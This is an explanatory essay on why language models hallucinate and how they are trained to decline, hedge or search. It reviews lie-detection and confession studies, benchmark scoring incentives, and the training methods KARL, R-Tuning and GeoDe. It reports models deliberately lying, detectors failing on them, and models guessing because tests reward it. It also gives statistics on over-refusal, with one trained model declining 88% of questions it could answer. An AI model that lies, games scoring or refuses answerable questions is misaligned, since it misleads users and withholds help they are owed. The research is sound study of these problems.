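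Detectors using activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models only prompted to lie. A language model that read the models' reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. But the researchers had chosen beliefs that showed in the reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

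### What models can confess

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to report their own misconduct. The models learned to report deliberate violations of safety rules but not hallucinations. Yona and colleagues, who cite this result, explain that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally.

This explanation fits ignorance and learned misconceptions well. A model that has learned that Oasis made their debut at King Tut's is not being dishonest when it says so. Yona and colleagues call confident errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can correct them. That claim is too strong for the confident errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, because those models had already answered correctly when given neutral prompts. They needed a way to retrieve a fact they already had, and training them on it again might not provide one.

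A more informative experiment would sort the false answers before asking for confessions. If the explanation is right, models should often confess to lies and rarely to misconceptions. Errors despite knowledge might fall in between, since a model could notice the mistake when it rechecks its answer in a neutral context. *The MASK Benchmark* provides some evidence about lies. After GPT-4o answered the pressure prompts, the researchers used a follow-up designed to remove the pressure and asked whether its answer had been true. Excluding evasive answers, its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts 84% of the time.

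## Guessing, declining, hedging or looking it up

A language model that lacks a fact can guess, decline to answer, hedge or look the fact up. Many models guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All three were wrong, as PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

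Their explanation, first published in 2025, is that pretraining leaves a model with errors about facts that follow no pattern, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

### Why pretraining produces errors

In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors at all. They then argue as follows:

1. Pretraining fits a model's probabilities to the training text, which makes the model roughly calibrated.
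2. Anyone can turn the model into a classifier by calling a statement valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability.
3. If this classifier makes mistakes, a calibrated model must also write false statements, at roughly twice the classifier's error rate or more.
4. No classifier can recognise the right answer for an arbitrary fact that the training text leaves out.
5. A calibrated model will therefore get some arbitrary facts wrong.

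The exact form of the third step is

err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, and err_class is the classifier's error rate on a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The factor of 2 comes from this even split. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false replies to a question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the classifier's cut-off. A question about a birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so |V| / |E| is about 0.5%. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and δ is 1%, at least about 18.5% of the model's replies will be false.

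This also explains why facts that appear only once in the training text matter, even though the model has seen them. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log. A formula due to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species at about 20%. In the same way, the share of birthdays that appear once in the training text estimates how often a model will have to state a birthday it has never seen. The model could say "I don't know", but a calibrated model imitates its training text, which mostly gives dates.

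The theory does not explain every error. Titles of academic papers usually appear many times on the web, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network is a worse way to store titles than a database.

*Innovation* (2026) points out a limit of an earlier version of the theory, which Kalai published with Santosh Vempala in 2024. That version has no separate notion of truth and counts anything the source documents could contain as a fact. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version distinguishes valid statements from false ones and assumes only that the training text is free of errors.

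Kalai and colleagues dispute some theorists' conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be bad at predicting text. Their bound on hallucination applies to models that have had only pretraining, so later training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer.

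### When guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. A model with probability p of being right can expect p points for answering and none for declining. Guessing therefore raises its expected score even when it is guessing an unknown birthday, where p is 1/365. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a hallucination.

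Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when

p > L / (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

To make answering pay only above a threshold t, a tester sets the penalty at t / (1 − t). (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.)

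Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The first three columns below are their percentages, and the others are calculated by applying the penalties to those percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |

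o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone, although it makes almost three times as many errors. GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. It still answered too many questions for a penalty of 1 point, because only 46% of its answers were right. At that penalty, both models would score lower than a model that declined every question, which would score zero.

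### What happens when the model is told the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests use an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and hold back when it isn't. In their 2026 paper, they tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA.

They first tested a remedy without stating any rule. Each model answered a question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If the answers matched, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined. The percentages below are calculated from the average scores in the paper.

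| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and one third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason not to use it.

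With the scoring rule in the prompt, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, however, the researchers replaced the agreement check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers, so that gain shows only that a second attempt helps.

The models did respond to the stated rule. Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.5 got 46% of the questions right when told to make its best guess, compared with 37% when told nothing, so it had been withholding some right answers. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question.

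### Is the marking really to blame?

Kalai and colleagues argue that greater accuracy will not eliminate guessing, because some questions will always lack an available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. They also argue that adding one good hallucination test would have little effect while hundreds of other tests reward guessing, so the main tests have to change.

SimpleQA supports this reply. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gives as many correct answers and as few wrong ones as possible, and the test counts refusals separately from errors, but developers often quote only the accuracy. The same page reports that o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models, declined more often than the ordinary models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI suggested that reasoning may help a model notice that it doesn't know. But o4-mini, also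 a reasoning model, declined only 1% of the questions, so reasoning alone evidently doesn't make a model cautious.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, provide direct evidence that marking incentives change what a model does. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by reinforcement learning on Natural Questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so wrong answers carried no penalty. The model declined 6% of the questions before training and none afterwards. Its errors also fell, from 55% to 44%, because it got more answers right.

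Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model might follow stated penalties in every test and still guess in ordinary use, where people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be. A test with an unstated penalty is closer to real conversations, but the model then has to judge how harmful a mistake would be. A wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry, for example, may be much more dangerous than one about an acronym.

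### Where current models stand

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a benchmark that tests models in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and penalizes errors. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for each wrong answer is 1. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. The October 2026 version is harder because it leaves out questions that most models had mastered, yet Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on it, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

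Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model on the benchmark, answering 68% of questions correctly. Its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers divided by all replies that are not fully right. That rate and the model's net score imply the following approximate figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
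|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, and Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first if it is more. Someone brainstorming names for a quiz team may prefer Claude Fable 5.1 because it gives more right answers, while a pharmacist may prefer Gemini 4 Carbon because it makes fewer mistakes.

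A low hallucination rate isn't enough for a high net score. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but is not among the top three for net score. These figures cannot show whether Gemini 4 Carbon is better at recognising what it doesn't know or just declines more readily. To find out, a tester would need to know how many questions it gets right when it has to answer all of them.

### Training a model to decline

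A developer who wants a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge boundary has to identify those questions. The method in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) and a similar one called R-Tuning do this before training. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the developer first tests the model on a set of questions. The developer keeps the answers to questions the model gets right, replaces the rest with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result.

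The labels depend on the definition of knowing. For example, a model named the genre of Mara Quill, the invented singer, correctly in 36% of its samples but never with greedy decoding, so it knows the genre if one correct sample is enough, but not if the greedy answer must be correct.

| Rule for counting a question as known | What the model learns to do with this question |
|---|---|
| The greedy answer is right | Decline |
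| More than half of the samples are right | Decline, in most cases |
| At least one of eight samples is right | Answer (97% of the time) |
| Ten samples are all right, or the question counts as unknown if all are wrong | Nothing, because the developer leaves the question out (99% of the time) |

None of these rules is correct for every purpose. If a correct answer scores one point and declining scores zero, answering at 36% confidence raises the expected score only when a wrong answer loses less than 0.36 / 0.64 ≈ 0.56 points. Choosing a rule therefore sets a penalty for errors, whether or not the developer has thought about one.

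### Labels that change during training

KARL, a method from Gao and colleagues, classifies questions as known or unknown during training. At each step, the model generates several answers to a question. If at least one is right, the question counts as known, and each right answer earns +1 while each error or refusal earns −1. If none is right, each refusal earns +1 and each error earns −1.

This rule encourages answering at fairly low confidence. Suppose seven of the eight replies in a group are answers, each with an independent chance p of being right. Declining in the eighth reply earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^7, while answering earns +1 with probability p, so answering is better when p is above about 20%. If only one of the other replies is an answer, the threshold rises to 50%. Declining therefore becomes more attractive the more often the model already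 declines the question.

Gao and colleagues found that this tendency can ruin training. With a fixed reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error, many groups early in training contained only errors and refusals, so declining scored higher than answering. In one run, the model soon declined every question. All its replies then received the same reward, which left it nothing more to learn from.

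KARL avoids this trap by training in two stages. In the first, half of the questions carry no penalty for errors, so the model practises answering. The second stage applies the changing labels to every question. The results below are for Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions, in percent, with scores calculated from them at two penalties.

| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
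|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt that allows declining | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Fixed labels (R-Tuning) | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 6.4 | −30.4 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed reward of +1, 0 or −1 | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning, and Gao and colleagues stress that it was also more accurate than the untrained model. But the model trained only on right answers reached 56.3%, so teaching Llama to decline reduced its accuracy by up to 13.6 points compared with what training could have achieved. Gao and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe KARL as a way to decline only beyond the knowledge boundary. KARL has the best score in the table when the penalty for a wrong answer is between about 0.5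 and 1.5 points. With a larger penalty, the fixed reward does better.

Over-refusal can lose many more correct answers on unfamiliar kinds of question. Before training, Llama got 82% of a set of multiple-choice science questions right. After R-Tuning on Natural Questions, it got 10% right and declined 88%. With KARL, it got 80% right.

### Why fixed labels go stale

A label such as "I don't know" describes the model at the time of labelling, and training changes the model. Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 38.7% to 56.3% when Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers, so it could learn to answer many questions that it first got wrong. Fixed labels would have taught it to decline those questions. Suppose a model wrongly answers "King Tut's" when the developer prepares the labels, and later training makes the right answer, "the Boardwalk", its most probable one. The old label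 then teaches the model to say "I don't know" to a question it can now answer.

Yona and colleagues describe this as a paradox. Pretrained models rarely express doubt, because most of the text they learn from is written confidently, so developers have to train them on examples of doubt. But the right examples depend on what the model knows at that moment. The opposite mistake can happen when fine-tuning on new facts makes the model forget an old one, because a label that still marks the old fact as known then trains the model to answer confidently without knowing the answer. Reusing one model's labels to train another causes the same problem.

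The results for KARL don't prove that stale labels caused R-Tuning's poor performance, because the two methods differ in many other ways, such as R-Tuning imitating written answers while KARL learns from rewards. When Gao and colleagues used changing labels without the initial practice stage, Llama got 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong, which is close to the result for the fixed reward. Most of KARL's advantage over that reward therefore seems to come from the practice stage. A better test of staleness would run KARL twice, once with changing labels and once with labels frozen at the start.

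### Leaving out the borderline cases

An and colleagues blame poor labels on questions that the model half knows. A lucky guess can make an unknown fact look known, and an answer in an unexpected format can make a known fact look unknown. Their method, GeoDe, removes such cases in three steps:

1. Put 10,000 TriviaQA questions to the model, and train a linear classifier on its activations to predict which ones it gets right.
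2. Apply the classifier to the remaining questions, and keep only the quarter that lie farthest from its dividing line.
3. Fine-tune the model to answer the kept questions on the known side and to decline those on the unknown side.

The main measure combines two F1 scores, one for answering questions that the original model got right and one for declining those it got wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters scored 77.6 with GeoDe and 75.0 with R-Tuning. It scored 73.2 when An and colleagues instead trained it on the quarter of questions nearest the classifier's dividing line. Near that line, the classifier did little better than guessing, with an AUROC below 0.6.

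A simpler filter did nearly as well, scoring 76.2. It kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all ten samples or in none. An and colleagues call this filter inferior to GeoDe, but it beat one of the two versions of GeoDe they tested. The version that reads the model's activations before the model answers scored 77.6, while the version that reads them after the answer scored 75.6.

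Removing borderline cases also leaves the model without examples of the hardest decisions, and GeoDe did not eliminate over-refusal. In another test, where the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the original model got 71% of questions right and 29% wrong. GeoDe reduced wrong answers to 9%, but right answers fell to between 52% and 56%. R-Tuning gave 61% right answers and 12% wrong ones, which is preferable to the better version of GeoDe unless a wrong answer loses at least 2 points.

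An and colleagues also varied the share of known questions in the training data. Models trained with a larger share gave more correct answers but also hallucinated more. They conclude that this kind of training cannot eliminate both over-refusal and hallucination.

### Hedged answers

When a model partly knows a fact, refusing to answer withholds what it does know. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 possible answers, and 60 of them are right. Stating them all as fact would produce 40 confident errors, while declining to answer would lose 60 right answers. Yona and colleagues propose that the model give the answers with a suitable expression of doubt. They would count only errors stated with confidence as hallucinations.

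The goal, called faithful uncertainty, is for the confidence a model expresses in words to match its internal confidence, meaning how likely it is to give the same answer again. If a model names the Boardwalk in six tries out of ten and other venues in the rest, it should answer, for example, "I think it was the Boardwalk, but I'm not sure". Doctors earn trust in a similar way, by separating firm diagnoses from first guesses.

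A hedged answer also lets users decide how much confidence they need, whereas a refusal applies the developer's threshold. Someone settling a casual argument can use an answer that is 60% likely to be right, while a journalist can check it before printing it. Hedging has little value at very low confidence. In a joking example from Kalai and colleagues, a model is "1/365 certain" of a birthday, and it would do better to say that it doesn't know.

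Yona and colleagues argue that faithful uncertainty is easier to achieve than perfect accuracy, because the model only has to report its own confidence, whether or not the answer is true. Current models still often sound sure of answers in which their internal confidence is low, and fine-tuning for chat tends to make them more overconfident. Reasoning models express their confidence better than other models, though several studies found that they hallucinate more.

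The proposal has met or invites several objections:

- **It lowers the hallucination rate by redefinition.** If a chatbot says "I think the dose is 50 milligrams, but I'm not certain" and the right dose is 5, the answer no longer counts as a hallucination, but it could still harm a patient. Testers can deal with this by reporting all errors as well as the confident ones.
- **People prefer decisive answers.** Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be small, such as a mark on one date in a biography or one line of code.
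- **Work on hedging may slow down work on accuracy.** They reply that developers already have strong reasons to make models more knowledgeable, and should continue.
- **A model may learn only the style of doubt.** It could hedge whenever a rare name appears, without using its internal confidence at all. Yona and colleagues recognise this risk and call for tests that change the internal state and check whether the words change too.

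A hedge is useful only if it varies from answer to answer, and ideally it also gives the reason for the doubt. A user who reads "It depends which watermelon you mean" can supply the missing detail, while one who reads "I don't remember" can look the answer up. Hedging doesn't help with errors the model makes confidently, which Yona and colleagues still count as hallucinations.

### When to search

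A search engine can supply a fact that the model's weights lack, but the model still has to decide when to use it. Let p be the chance that the model is right from memory, s the chance that it is right after searching, and c the cost of the search in points. With a penalty of L for a wrong answer, searching is better than answering from memory if

(s − p)(1 + L) > c.

If s is 0.95 and c is 0.2, the model should search when its confidence is below 75% with no penalty, or below 90% with a penalty of 3. Both rules require a reliable estimate of p.

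A developer could avoid the problem by making the model search every time, and this is sensible if searches are fast and cheap. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which search agents searched more than they needed to. A model that doesn't monitor its own confidence may also fail to search when it should. The surrounding software then has to decide when to search, using crude rules based on the type of question.

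Tests that mark only the final answer don't reveal this weakness. A model that searches for everything can score well without any awareness of what it knows, and this shows only when the search fails or returns something odd. Yona and colleagues suggest that tests should also penalise needless searches and cases where a model trusts a source that contradicts what it reliably knows.

Kalai and colleagues point out that if a model's search finds nothing useful, a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards a guess. Searching also won't help a model count the letters in a word.

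A model can still answer wrongly after a search has found the right answer. In An and colleagues' test, the original model got 29% of the questions wrong even though the answer was in the prompt. When the researchers added related passages that did not contain the answer, its error rate rose to 36%. If a model is already sure of a fact, s can therefore be lower than p, and searching may do more harm than good. When a page contradicts what the model learned in training, the model also has to choose between them.
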